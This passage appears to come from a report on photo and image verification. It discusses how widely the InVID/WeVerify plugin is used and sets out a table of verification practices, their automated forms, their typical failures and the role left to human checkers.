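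DW reported 57,000 weekly users of the plugin in February 2022, and the Chrome Web Store lists 100,000 users for *Fake news debunker by InVID & WeVerify*. People probably find it useful, but these counts don't measure whether it helps them reach more correct verdicts. Researchers could test that by giving the same new cases to verifiers with and without the plugin and comparing their errors and speed.

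Findings from such a trial would not apply directly to a chatbot. A journalist can ignore a bad search result or try another crop, but when software checks 100,000 answers, nobody looks at most of the results.

### The practices and their automatic forms

| Practice | Automatic form | What it can settle | Main failure | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier copies | Image search and comparison of the matches | That a picture is older than the event in its caption | Missed copies and unreliable dates | Trying other crops and judging unfamiliar sites |
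| Examining the file | Metadata reader, signature validator and watermark detector | Who signed a file, and whether it has changed since | Most files have no signed record or watermark | Investigating a disputed detection |
| Finding the place | Location estimate, then comparison with map imagery | That a claimed country is very unlikely, or the exact spot if enough features match | Estimates too rough to test a street | Confirming the match |
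| Finding the date | Range from dated copies and visible clues, plus a shadow calculation | That a claimed date is impossible | One misread clue can shift the whole range | Choosing clues and measuring shadows |
| Finding the photographer | Search of credits and signed records | Whom a news agency credits | Mistaking the uploader for the photographer | Contacting the source |
| Establishing the motive | Search for a statement by the photographer | What the photographer has said publicly | Presenting a plausible motive as fact | Interviewing the photographer |
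| Comparing words with evidence | A verdict for each claim | Whether good evidence contradicts a specific claim | Giving a verdict when the evidence is insufficient | Resolving conflicts between sources |
| Showing the reasoning | Comparison with the log and a crop of each visible clue | Whether a reported search took place and a clue is in the picture | Missing logs, and real clues that don't support the answer | Judging whether the evidence justifies the conclusion |
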